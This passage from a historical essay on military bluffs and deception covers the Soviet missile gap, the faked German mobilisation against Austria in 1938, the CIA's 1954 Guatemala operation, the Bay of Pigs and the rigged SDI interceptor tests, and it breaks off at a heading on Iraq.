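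This argument was hard to refute because that meant proving a negative. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many from a list the Air Force had kept to itself. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four other sites possible and none probable. Proctor and Inlow also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Poor photography could explain a missing launch pad, but not the absence of so many workers. Even so, Proctor and Inlow continued to forecast hundreds of launchers, because the Soviet Union kept testing the R-7 and they could see no reason for the tests except a plan to deploy it widely.

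In September 1961 the Air Force was still defending an estimate of about 50 Soviet ICBMs, partly on the grounds that Soviet "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This reasoning helped Khrushchev's bluff, because it treated his threats as evidence of the weapons that were supposed to support them.

The dispute reached Congress early in 1960. A year earlier, the defence secretary had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union would probably build rather than the most it could build. This method was sounder, since the old one had compared a Soviet maximum with the American plan, but to some senators the change looked convenient. On 29 January Allen Dulles, the director of the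 CIA, testified that the Soviet Union had "a few, say ten" ICBMs ready, and a Senate lawyer cross-examined him for the rest of the afternoon.

John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, made the missile gap a campaign issue. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a letter by Dulles to show that Kennedy had received a briefing of more than two hours on 23 July, which covered Soviet missiles, although he is commonly excused as not having seen the intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Dulles could not have settled the matter anyway, because the agencies disagreed. A week later they issued their most divided estimate, with 36 dissenting footnotes, and Kennedy could honestly side with the Air Force.

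Khrushchev did not cause this quarrel, but his claims were useful to officers who wanted bigger budgets and to politicians who wanted to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy. Both groups repeated the claims to an audience that would not have trusted Khrushchev.

### How the truth came out

On 5 August 1957 a U-2 following a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the Tyuratam test range from a distance. Another flew directly over it on 28 August, two days after TASS announced the missile test. The U-2s took excellent pictures of the test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviet army might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests and the prospects for arms control, stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

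The flights resumed, and on 1 May 1960 the pilot Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph Tyuratam and suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Soviet air defences shot him down over Sverdlovsk. Parkinson and Potter think the planned mission would have identified the launch facilities at both northern sites. The shootdown ended all U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and in October Proctor reported that he could not foresee any major breakthrough.

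His report was too pessimistic, because by then the United States had a working spy satellite. The Corona programme, which dropped its exposed film to earth in a capsule, had its first full success in August 1960 on the fourteenth attempt. That one satellite covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. Its pictures were much less sharp and contained no direct evidence of ICBMs. The next successful satellite, launched on 10 December, photographed the missile site at Plesetsk.

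On 25 October 1960 Moscow radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. The CIA noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to Tyuratam, where the test range had fallen silent. Over the following months, sources described an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds of people. Analysts gradually worked out that a new ICBM had blown up during its first launch attempt. If the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the R-7, it had less reason to deploy the R-7 in large numbers.

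Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, offered his services to the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. According to a report of 16 May, he told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. One agent's word could not settle the question, but after reading the first report Inlow recognised that the American evidence for mass production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

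The agencies cut their forecast in June 1961, but they still could not tell whether they were seeing few missiles because few existed or because they were looking in the wrong places. Satellite photographs from that summer settled the question. They showed three ICBM complexes under construction, with launch pads closely resembling a pair that Soviet crews had built at Tyuratam for the new missile. Such sites were large, fixed and slow to build, so photographs could reveal how many existed. Yur'ya, the most advanced site, had been under construction for at least two years and was still unfinished, so the Soviet Union could not suddenly produce a large force.

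On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and thought the number would not rise much for some months (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961, later published by the State Department). The lower figure allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo. The American Prospect (1994) describes an estimate from later in 1961 that showed four missiles, all at Plesetsk. That matches the true total but is lower than any figure in the September estimate.

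The same estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. So by 1961 the Soviet Union could have destroyed London with rockets, a threat that had been a bluff in 1956.

### What Gilpatric told Moscow

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he had found no missile gap. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that this embarrassed the White House. On 25 September 1961 the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a gap, reported the main finding of the new estimate in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs, too few to consider a surprise attack.

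The administration made it official on 21 October, when Gilpatric spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. The excerpts in Time include American numbers but no Soviet ones. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air. He also said that, even after a surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He dismissed Soviet rocket threats as "bluster". The website Realtime1960s quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, which was the closest he came to mentioning the satellites.

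Kennedy read the speech in advance, his national security adviser drafted parts of it and the secretary of state made changes. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric said the administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces. He left for Europe immediately afterwards and found that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. American officials also gave detailed briefings to allied governments, some of which they knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

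When Washington exposed the bluff in public, it gave up the advantage of watching Khrushchev act on the false assumption that Americans believed him. But if it had stayed silent, his threats would have continued, and frightened allies might have pressed it to give way over Berlin.

### What Khrushchev gained and lost

*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats the claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West and exploit strategic weapons for political ends, and contrasts what Soviet leaders threatened with what they could have done. A later CIA study similarly concluded that Moscow used deceptive missile claims and early technical successes to make up for its shortage of bombers and ICBMs. Such claims cost far less than the weapons, and Soviet resources were already strained.

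Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled asking his father why he exaggerated. His father replied that the number of missiles was not so important, and "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." This is compatible with a defensive motive, since the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union throughout these years, and a leader in that position might bluff simply to discourage an attack. But deterrence alone does not explain the six-month deadline on Berlin. A leader who only wanted to prevent an attack had no need to back demands with his missiles, so on this point Horelick and Rush have the better case.

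Khrushchev gained prestige from the Suez crisis and perhaps helped hurry a cease-fire that American pressure was already bringing about. He got less over Berlin. The Western governments stayed united, and his deadline for a treaty passed in May 1959 without one, though he did get a conference of foreign ministers and an invitation to visit the United States. He renewed the demand in 1961, and in August East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its people from leaving but did not remove the Western garrisons.

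Khrushchev dropped his second deadline on 17 October 1961, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused the retreat. Alsop's column may have contributed, since it had appeared more than three weeks earlier and Soviet diplomats read the *Washington Post*. But Khrushchev also had other reasons to retreat, because the Berlin Wall had already solved East Germany's most urgent problem.

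Khrushchev's missile claims did not get him his way over Berlin, even while many Americans believed them. The claims failed because they exaggerated his capability but could not show that he would risk Soviet cities, which American bombers could still reach, for a German treaty.

The missile scare also gave the United States political reasons to build faster. After the test and Sputnik, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, before the Soviet Union did, and never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union. The American Prospect puts the US arsenal in autumn 1961 at 185 ICBMs, which is higher than most counts, and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

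Kennedy's administration kept expanding the force after learning that the missile gap was false. In the speech that exposed the bluff, Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. The Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and later asked for 2,000. After months of argument, McNamara recommended 1,000. Khrushchev's claims were only partly responsible for this number, because the Air Force was also competing with the Navy, but they had helped lead the public and Congress to expect a large programme. By mid-1963 the Soviet Union had only 91 launchers.

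Soviet leaders may also have misled themselves. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) described Khrushchev in particular as deeply impressed by how much he thought missiles had improved his strategic position. If so, his own propaganda had encouraged him to press harder over Berlin than his real forces justified.

### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. It had few missiles that could reach the United States and hundreds that could reach only Europe and other nearby targets. According to a common explanation, Khrushchev could wait for his new ICBMs while Americans overestimated how many he had, but once Washington announced in autumn 1961 that it knew the truth, he needed real missiles within range. The quickest way to get them was to move medium-range missiles closer. He planned to install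 40 launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet launchers that could hit the United States, since he had 38 ICBM launchers at home in mid-1962.

The arithmetic is good evidence that Khrushchev cared about the balance, but weaker evidence that the exposure mattered. He had always known how few ICBMs he had, and American strength was growing whether or not Gilpatric talked about it, so he might have sent the missiles even if Washington had kept quiet. To show that the speech made a difference, a historian would need evidence that Soviet leaders had relied on American ignorance and changed their plans when it ended. The speech did come first, but Khrushchev made the decision in the spring of 1962, at least six months later. By then, American Jupiter missiles in Turkey had become operational, and Washington was continuing its covert campaign against Fidel Castro's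 government.

Khrushchev said that he wanted to protect Cuba, which exiles had invaded with American support in April 1961. American officials took this motive seriously. In a memorandum of 17 October 1962, reproduced in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the CIA director John McCone listed first among Soviet purposes what the missiles would provide for Cuba. Defending Cuba does not explain the whole deployment, because Soviet troops with short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion at less risk. Missiles that could reach Washington make more sense as part of the wider contest with the United States.

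Gilpatric disagreed with those who saw the missiles mainly as an attempt to change the strategic balance. In another interview, from WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called the deployment an important tactical step that would have complicated American policy in NATO and Berlin. His view is consistent with a narrower claim, that the exposure took away a means of pressure over Berlin and made Khrushchev look for another.

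Another explanation for Cuba is that Khrushchev believed his rocket threats had worked at Suez in 1956 and kept taking similar risks. The two explanations are compatible. The apparent success at Suez could have taught him to use missiles for political ends, and the exposure of his bluff could have convinced him that he needed real ones. In Cuba in 1962 he hid real missiles, intending to reveal them when they were ready, whereas in 1959 he had advertised missiles that he did not have. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the sites before Soviet crews had finished them.

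## Exaggerated forces behind two political takeovers: Austria 1938 and Guatemala 1954

Khrushchev aimed his missile claims at whole governments, but in Austria in 1938 and Guatemala in 1954 a foreign power needed only a few people inside the target state to give way. In Austria these included the president, who had to approve an appointment, and in Guatemala the colonels, who had to abandon their commander-in-chief. Sympathisers and agents were already working against both governments from within, backed in part by a military threat that was partly invented.

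### The sham mobilisation against Austria

The Austrian Nazi party was illegal but active in 1938. On 12 February, Hitler received Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor, at his house above Berchtesgaden. Hitler's most important demand was that Schuschnigg appoint Arthur Seyss-Inquart, a lawyer who sympathised with the Nazis, as minister of the interior and security. That would put Seyss-Inquart in charge of the police.

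Hitler had brought three generals, including Wilhelm Keitel, who had become chief of the armed forces high command about a week earlier. According to TracesOfWar, Keitel later admitted that their presence was a "military demonstration", though he claimed not to have known why Hitler had summoned him. Schuschnigg signed a protocol at eleven that night. Alfred Jodl, who worked under Keitel, wrote in his diary that the chancellor was under the "heaviest political and military pressure". The American prosecutor Sidney Alderman read the entry to the court in November 1945, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1945).

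The protocol still needed the approval of the Austrian president, Wilhelm Miklas. On 13 February Keitel called Jodl and Admiral Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, to his apartment and told them that Hitler wanted them to keep up the pressure until the 15th by faking military action. Hitler approved their proposals early the next morning. The first item in Keitel's *Proposals to Hitler for military actions* (1938) was to take no real preparatory measures and move no troops, and the rest listed signs for the Austrians to notice.

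| Sign | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| Leave cancelled in the area of the Munich army corps | Rumour |
| Railway wagons gathering in Munich, Augsburg and Regensburg | Rumour |
| Reinforcements at police stations on the border | Rumour |
| The German military attaché in Vienna called to Berlin | True |
| Mountain troops about to hold manoeuvres around Berchtesgaden | Rumour, with some real winter manoeuvres near the border |
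| Busy radio traffic around Munich and between Munich and Berlin | Staged |
| Training flights | Real |

Informers in Austria, German customs officers and travelling agents were to spread the rumours. None of the rumours mentioned an invasion, but Austrian officials would infer one from small details that a railwayman or a border guard might plausibly pick up. Garbo's agents later used the same method when they reported shoulder badges in Scotland. The attaché's journey was useful because the Austrians could verify it.

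Canaris went to Munich on 14 February to start the deception measures. In his diary entry for that day, Jodl wrote that "the effect is quick and strong" and that Austrians believed Germany was making serious military preparations. Miklas approved the agreement. Alderman told the court that the rumours had worked.

The evidence for this is thin. Jodl was one of the deceivers, and if he wrote the entry on the day it is dated, he was judging a few hours' results. He recorded what Austrians believed, but not that the belief changed anyone's decision. Alderman inferred the effect from Miklas's later approval of the agreement and cited no Austrian witness for it.

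Schuschnigg had also signed before the sham began. On 26 February Franz von Papen, a German diplomat who had been at Berchtesgaden, asked him whether he would have made the concessions without pressure. "To be honest, no," Schuschnigg answered, according to Papen's notes. He meant the pressure at the meeting, where real generals were in the house.

Miklas's behaviour a month later is another reason for doubt. On 11 March he held out for hours against a German ultimatum backed by a real army, so rumours about railway wagons are unlikely to have frightened him more. But he had much less to lose in February, when Germany wanted one ministry, than in March, when it wanted the whole government. In the opening section's model, a target gives way to a weaker threat when the demand is smaller, so the rumours may have been enough. The sham probably helped Miklas to accept a concession that his chancellor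 had already made.

### The real army in March

The February concession gave the Nazis a minister who worked with them, Seyss-Inquart. On 9 March Schuschnigg announced a plebiscite on Austrian independence for the 13th. The illegal Nazi party had heard of the plan that morning. Seyss-Inquart had promised to keep it secret, but he let the party's leaders understand that their information was correct. He also helped to write a letter of protest to Schuschnigg, and one of the leaders flew a copy to Hitler that afternoon.

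Hitler ordered the mobilisation of an army at 6.30 p.m. on 10 March. His directive the next day required the invasion force to be ready by noon on the 12th, less than 42 hours after the order. The plan, named Otto, was already listed in standing instructions in force since July 1937, which lawyers cited when they questioned Jodl in 1946 (transcript, Harvard Law School). In February, therefore, Germany had not prepared an invasion but could have done so within days, so Keitel's staff had exaggerated the German army's readiness rather than its strength.

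On 11 March Germany demanded a government under Seyss-Inquart by 7.30 p.m. and threatened to send troops across the border at eight. Schuschnigg, who had already cancelled the plebiscite, resigned, but Miklas still refused the demand. After eight o'clock the Nazi party's paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, occupied government buildings in Vienna and then took over the provinces. Hitler ordered the invasion at 8.45 p.m. The record on PHDN includes a telephone call in which one of his envoys confirmed that Seyss-Inquart "agrees" to a telegram, urgently needed by Berlin, that asked for German troops. The Germans had therefore also invented the request for their invasion. Their troops crossed the border on 12 March.

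Friedrich Rainer, one of the Austrian Nazis who led the takeover, reported that the party carried it out, supported by Hitler's threat of invasion and Seyss-Inquart's legal position. He had every reason to exaggerate the party's role, so his acknowledgment of the threat is significant. He added that the party's action and Seyss-Inquart's skill made sense only in relation to Hitler's decision to settle the Austrian question under any circumstances. By then, few Austrian officials could have doubted that the German army would come. A year later, Hácha was in a similar position when he gave way to the threat against Prague, with German troops already under orders to march.

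### Castillo Armas and the radio station

Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company and relied on Communist allies. The CIA's operation to remove him, PBSUCCESS, used Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled Guatemalan colonel. Castillo Armas had a few hundred men, mostly refugees and mercenaries, while the Guatemalan army had several thousand.

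The most detailed evidence comes from the CIA's own classified account, published in *Secret History* (Cullather and Gleijeses, 1999). According to the bookseller AbeBooks, Nick Cullather wrote it in the 1990s as a training manual for covert operators, with full access to the CIA's archives. Many of the cables are in *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, a collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

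The CIA ran a clandestine radio station for the rebels. When Castillo Armas attacked on the evening of 18 June 1954, the CIA had already given the station a text announcing that "armed groups of our liberation movement are advancing everywhere throughout the country." The text also called the attack a national uprising and denied that any foreign power was involved. The day before, the operation's headquarters in Florida had reported that arrests had demoralised Castillo Armas's organisation inside Guatemala, frightened it into inactivity or badly disorganised it. He had little left except his men outside the country.

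The CIA also suggested rumours for its agents to spread. One claimed that Soviet commissars had landed, and another that Árbenz had already fled and a double supplied by Soviet intelligence was speaking from the palace. To influence independent reporting, the agency's director, Allen Dulles, complained to the publisher of the *New York Times* about Sydney Gruson, a correspondent whose articles irritated the CIA, and the newspaper soon moved him elsewhere.

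The aircraft were real but few. On 17 June headquarters promised one fighter over the capital on the 18th and three on the 19th, armed for defence only. Nicaragua's ambassador in Washington had arranged to buy three more F-47 fighter-bombers from the American government. The CIA thought the US Air Force could hand them over in Miami by 22 or 23 June, and American pilots under contract to Nicaragua were to fly them from there. Six fighters would have meant little in a larger war, but the CIA station in Guatemala saw no air opposition at all, so a single aircraft could fly low over the president's palace without much danger.

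### What the Guatemalan officers believed

The CIA's plan depended on the Guatemalan army turning against the regime, and according to a draft memorandum of 1 June, the main question was what would persuade its officers to do so. On the same day a CIA officer who signed himself Graham L. Page warned that some of the most important colonels detested Castillo Armas and saw his campaign as a foreign invasion. If the CIA brought him into its approaches to them, Page wrote, they would probably defend Árbenz more firmly. Making Castillo Armas's army look bigger could therefore have backfired.

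Page thought that only a clear threat of intervention by the United States itself might move these men. They would like American marines no better than Castillo Armas's rebels, but they could avoid the marines by overthrowing Árbenz and taking power themselves, which Page called an "easy way out".

Events over the next two weeks fitted his argument. The government carried out mass arrests and house searches, and on 8 June it suspended constitutional guarantees. Page reported that there was "not a ghost of a chance" of winning over the high command while the government looked strong and believed that Washington had given up on acting alone. The CIA was already spreading rumours and making broadcasts, but these were not swaying the officers, who did not fear the United States.

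On 15 June headquarters told the CIA station in Guatemala City to strengthen its message to a leading officer, whose name is still secret, by saying that the United States and other American countries would certainly intervene by force if the present methods failed. The officer agreed to act, but two days later he reported that the army and the government did not believe anything would happen. He summed up their opinion as "nothing but psychological stunt." He begged for a bomb on the racecourse near the airport and low passes over the city, insisting that a show of strength would win over the army. Headquarters refused the bomb, partly because it might kill people needlessly, but sent fighters.

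The officers had heard threats for weeks and had discounted them, as Fearon's rational opponent would. The aircraft were harder to dismiss because Castillo Armas could not have bought and flown modern fighters by himself. Each one was evidence that a richer government was behind him.

### From the attack to Árbenz's resignation

The Guatemalan government was not surprised, because a minister had told military and political officials on 15 June that Castillo Armas planned to rise on the 18th or 19th. His men met fierce resistance at Zacapa, in the east, and at Puerto Barrios, on the coast, according to a paper by the historian Douglas Kraft quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2004). On 20 June the CIA told President Eisenhower that the outcome was "very much in doubt" and that the controlling factor was the army, which had given no clear sign of its intentions (*Memorandum by the Director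 of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the President*, 1954).

Árbenz also seemed unsure of the army. According to Time's *Guatemala Battle of the Backyard*, he hesitated for a day or two before putting his officers to the test, then sent a picked force of 500 men towards Zacapa in slow trucks. That was about the size of Castillo Armas's entire force, and the rest of the army was still available. By then the CIA was jamming Guatemalan radio, broadcasting reports of an advancing rebel force that did not exist, and dropping small bombs on the capital.

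On 27 June the chief of the armed forces, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, telephoned the American ambassador, John Peurifoy, and asked him to come to his house. The defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of the air force were also there. Díaz said that bombing had virtually wiped out the towns of Zacapa and Chiquimula, and that the dead lay unburied in the streets of Zacapa (telegram in the collection of the Office of the Historian). He was probably exaggerating, because the rebels had only a handful of aircraft. Although Castillo Armas was supposedly the enemy, the officers made their appeal to the American ambassador.

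Árbenz resigned that evening. In his farewell broadcast he accused the United States of supplying the attackers' airmen. According to Peurifoy's telegram of 28 June, *The Ambassador in Guatemala (Peurifoy) to the Department of State* (1954), he told Díaz he was astounded that Díaz had allowed this. Later on the morning of the 28th, Díaz and two other colonels formed a junta, contrary to what Peurifoy thought they had agreed the night before. By the 29th Elfego Monzón, the colonel whom the CIA considered friendly, had taken over the junta and wanted a cease-fire. According to a cable published by the Office of the Historian, the CIA at once ordered its aircraft to keep away from the capital, confirming the officers' belief that the United States could stop the bombing.

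### Did the broadcasts persuade Guatemala?

One explanation for Árbenz's fall is that the radio station convinced the public, and then the president, that a large army was approaching. This explanation has some support. The government reacted to the propaganda with arrests and censorship, and false reports must have made it harder for anyone in the capital to know what was happening in the east.

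But the CIA expected little from the public. In guidance of 13 June, it told stations that too little time was left to fundamentally change the opinions of large groups, and that members of the armed forces were the most important audience. A CIA list of captured Guatemalan papers includes telegrams from 19 to 29 June about peasants organising to defend the government. Some show that the news of Árbenz's resignation came as a shock, which would be less likely if people had believed that the rebels were winning everywhere.

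Kraft writes that Árbenz was fully aware of Castillo Armas's weakness and trusted his army to win. If so, the invented army did not deceive Árbenz into resigning. His mistake was trusting his own officers.

The other explanation is that the officers feared the United States. Kraft adds that senior officers began to worry that it might invade if the rebels failed. On this account, defeating Castillo Armas would have made matters worse, because the officers would then have had to fight the American army. Unlike the first explanation, this accounts for why a much larger army did not crush a few hundred men. It also fits Page's memorandum, the failure to win over the high command when Washington seemed to have lost interest, and the officers' decision to call Peurifoy.

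The officers had other motives besides fear of an invasion. Árbenz said on 11 June that the army was trying to persuade him to get rid of the Communists. He refused, and he was prepared to arm workers and peasants, which would have ended the officers' monopoly of force. Some of them may have wanted him gone for that reason and used the American threat as an excuse. The bombing was also frightening in itself. Still, the officers had held most of these grievances for some time without acting. They acted after ten days of visible American support for the rebels.

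The opening section's model helps explain why a doubtful threat could be enough, since a target that loses little by yielding should give way even to a threat that is probably empty. Subversion makes coercion easier because most of the loss falls on people other than those who have to yield. A government that gives up a province bears the loss itself, but the Guatemalan colonels would lose very little by giving up Árbenz, since they expected to keep the army and gain the government. If an officer counts an American invasion as a loss of 100 and the president's fall as a loss of 10, he should give way if he thinks the chance of an invasion is above one in ten.

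The threat may well have been a bluff about American resolve. Nobody doubted that the United States could invade Guatemala. But while CIA headquarters was telling its contact that Washington would certainly use force, it expected to respond to a failed attack with a long campaign to build up resistance inside the country. Eisenhower might still have decided to send troops, but no cable from those weeks gave the CIA's officers a reason to promise that he would.

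The invented army worked largely because the officers thought the US military stood behind it. Castillo Armas's phantom columns were little threat on their own, and on 17 June the army was still dismissing them as talk. But they gave the officers a force to surrender to, and they prolonged the crisis while the fighter planes made it clear that the United States was funding the operation. The same broadcasts on behalf of a colonel without a powerful backer would probably have led to his arrest.

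The United States kept its part out of the official record for decades. The State Department's 1983 volume on the period left out the CIA's role, although its compiler had tried to include references to the operation. Critical reviews helped bring about a 1991 law requiring a complete record, and in the early 1990s the CIA's directors acknowledged the operation. The preface to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003) describes this history and calls the 1983 volume incomplete and flawed. The secrecy was mainly meant for audiences other than the Guatemalan officers, who had to know that Washington was involved for the threat to work.

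### The Bay of Pigs

Seven years later the CIA tried something similar against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. An article in Lobster (2010) argues that success in Guatemala had made the agency complacent. The plan again combined a small exile force, a few bombers, a radio station that called on soldiers to revolt, and a pretence that the United States was not involved.

On 15 April 1961 eight B-26 bombers with Cuban air force markings attacked Castro's airfields. Another landed in Miami, where its pilot claimed to be a defector. Reporters soon noticed that the nose of his aircraft differed from those on Cuban B-26s. President Kennedy then cancelled a second strike, and the surviving Cuban aircraft sank or disabled two of the invaders' ships. About 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April. The CIA also sent boats with sound equipment to simulate a landing in western Cuba, which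 reportedly drew Castro away from the real one briefly. His forces had won by 19 April and took more than 1,100 prisoners.

Castro knew the landing was small because his troops had surrounded it and his pilots were flying over it. Árbenz had also known that his attackers were weak, so this knowledge alone does not explain why one government survived and the other fell. The larger difference was in the army. Castro had disbanded the old Cuban army in 1959 and replaced it with his own guerrillas, whose commanders owed their positions to the revolution and faced prison, exile or death if the government fell. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, one of the most important of them, had been living in Guatemala City when Árbenz fell, and had concluded that a revolution must not depend on the old officers. Castro had also armed a large civilian militia, as Árbenz had threatened to do, and his police arrested tens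 of thousands of suspected opponents when the attack began.

The threat behind the landing was also weaker. On 12 April, five days before the exiles went ashore, Kennedy announced at a press conference that American forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions. He wanted to hide the American role, but his statement also gave Cuban officers reason to think they had only 1,400 exiles to beat. Some of the planners seem to have expected him to send troops rather than let the landing fail, but he didn't.

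## Weapons that outsiders cannot inspect: missile defence, Iraq and military AI

Satellite photographs settled the argument over Soviet missiles in 1961, but they are much less useful for judging whether an interceptor can hit a warhead in space, whether a government has kept some nerve agent, or how good a piece of software is. In these cases outsiders depend on the owner's own tests and declarations, and on guesses about what the owner wants them to think.

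### A bomb on the target

In the 1970s the US Army began work on an interceptor that would destroy a nuclear warhead by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not steer them accurately enough to hit a warhead directly. The new one found its target with an infrared sensor and unfolded a frame about four metres across to improve its chance of a collision. The Army tested it four times in 1983 and 1984, in the Homing Overlay Experiment. Each time, a missile from California carried a dummy warhead towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, and the Army launched the interceptor at it. The first three attempts missed. The fourth, on 10 June 1984, hit the target more than 160 kilometres up, at a closing speed of about six kilometres a second.

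A Soviet observer tracking such a test would have seen two objects converge and then a cloud of debris, which could have come from a collision or from an explosion on the target. Officials tried to exploit this by loading the target with explosives and a sensor, so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. According to European Stars and Stripes (1994), they hoped to change Soviet views of American missile defences, influence arms control negotiations and affect Soviet spending on countermeasures. In Jervis's terms, the explosion would have been a forged index. But the interceptor missed by too much for a fake hit to fool anyone.

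The story came out in August 1993, when four unnamed former Reagan administration officials spoke to the *New York Times*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, they alleged that officials had rigged the successful fourth test as well, and that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars. Another claim was that the target had carried a beacon to guide the interceptor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* objected that the accusers were anonymous, while officials with direct knowledge of the tests denied foul play.

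Senator David Pryor asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, to look into the matter. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed but rejected most of the claims about the fourth test.

| Allegation | What the GAO concluded |
|---|---|
| Officials planned to deceive Moscow | True for the first two tests; they dropped the plan before the third |
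| They faked the hit in the fourth test | The interceptor really struck the target, and the collision destroyed it |
| A beacon guided the interceptor | The interceptor's own infrared sensor guided it |
| They misled Congress | They reported the result fairly, but never disclosed the deception plan or the changes to the target |

The changes to the target made the fourth test easier than a real attack would have been. Technicians had given the target an infrared signature 110 per cent stronger than the realistic one in the original proposal. The GAO thought this reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. Pryor disagreed and remained convinced that the changes were part of a pattern of deception. The Pentagon had trouble convincing people that the hit was real because it had once planned to fake one.

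### What Soviet planners did about missile defence

President Reagan announced his plan for missile defence in March 1983. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, and the Soviet government repeatedly denounced it. The deception could have contributed to this reaction only if Soviet officials had noticed the tests and drawn the intended conclusion.

The best evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official who supervised the Soviet defence industry. Podvig uses them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct Soviet decisions. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, after the two tests with a deception plan, and none concerned anything that could be linked to SDI. Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically consider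 SDI until about 1985. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to return to arms control talks, without significantly changing its 1983 positions.

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for weapons in space. Most of the projects were years old, and the defence industry had bundled them together to secure money, so the programmes are poor evidence that the deceivers caused the wasteful spending they wanted. Many of the projects never got beyond paper studies. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending. He attributes the 1985 decision largely to industry lobbying and to fears that the United States would abandon existing arms control treaties.

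Podvig's documents do show a Soviet reaction to a different American test. In November 1984, two weeks after the United States tested an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon for the second time, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon of its own. He describes no such link to the Homing Overlay tests.

The Soviet defence industry also prepared a display. In 1985 the government ordered it to launch a prototype laser spacecraft, Skif-DM, as early as 1986, although this would be only a mock-up with little working equipment. The launch was meant partly to prove at home that the industry could build such spacecraft. By the time Skif-DM was ready, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was trying to get space weapons banned, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. Skif-DM was launched in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit.

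Soviet leaders did take SDI seriously. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) quotes the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev: "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Westwick argues that Moscow had a neglected fear that lasers in orbit could strike targets on the ground almost without warning. The Homing Overlay interceptor could not have aroused that fear, because it was launched from the ground and could hit only objects in space. Soviet officials also had great faith in American engineering, so they needed little encouragement from a faked test.

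The unnamed officials of 1993 also spoke of other false data, and the GAO's study of the four tests did not settle whether that claim was true. Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, found a history of disinformation around the programme and always felt that it had played some role in ending the Cold War. Some deception may have reached Moscow by means other than those tests, but Podvig's documents are hard to reconcile with the claim that it led the Soviets to spend tens of billions of extra dollars.

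One lasting Soviet response to SDI was to develop missiles that could get past it. Soviet designers worked on decoys, faster boosters and a gliding warhead, all much cheaper than copying the American programme. One of these projects led to the Topol-M missile, which Russia deployed in 1997, and Russia tested the gliding warhead again in 2004. If American officials did exaggerate their missile defences, they gave the Soviet Union another reason to improve the weapons that threatened American cities.

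### Iraq's missing weapons

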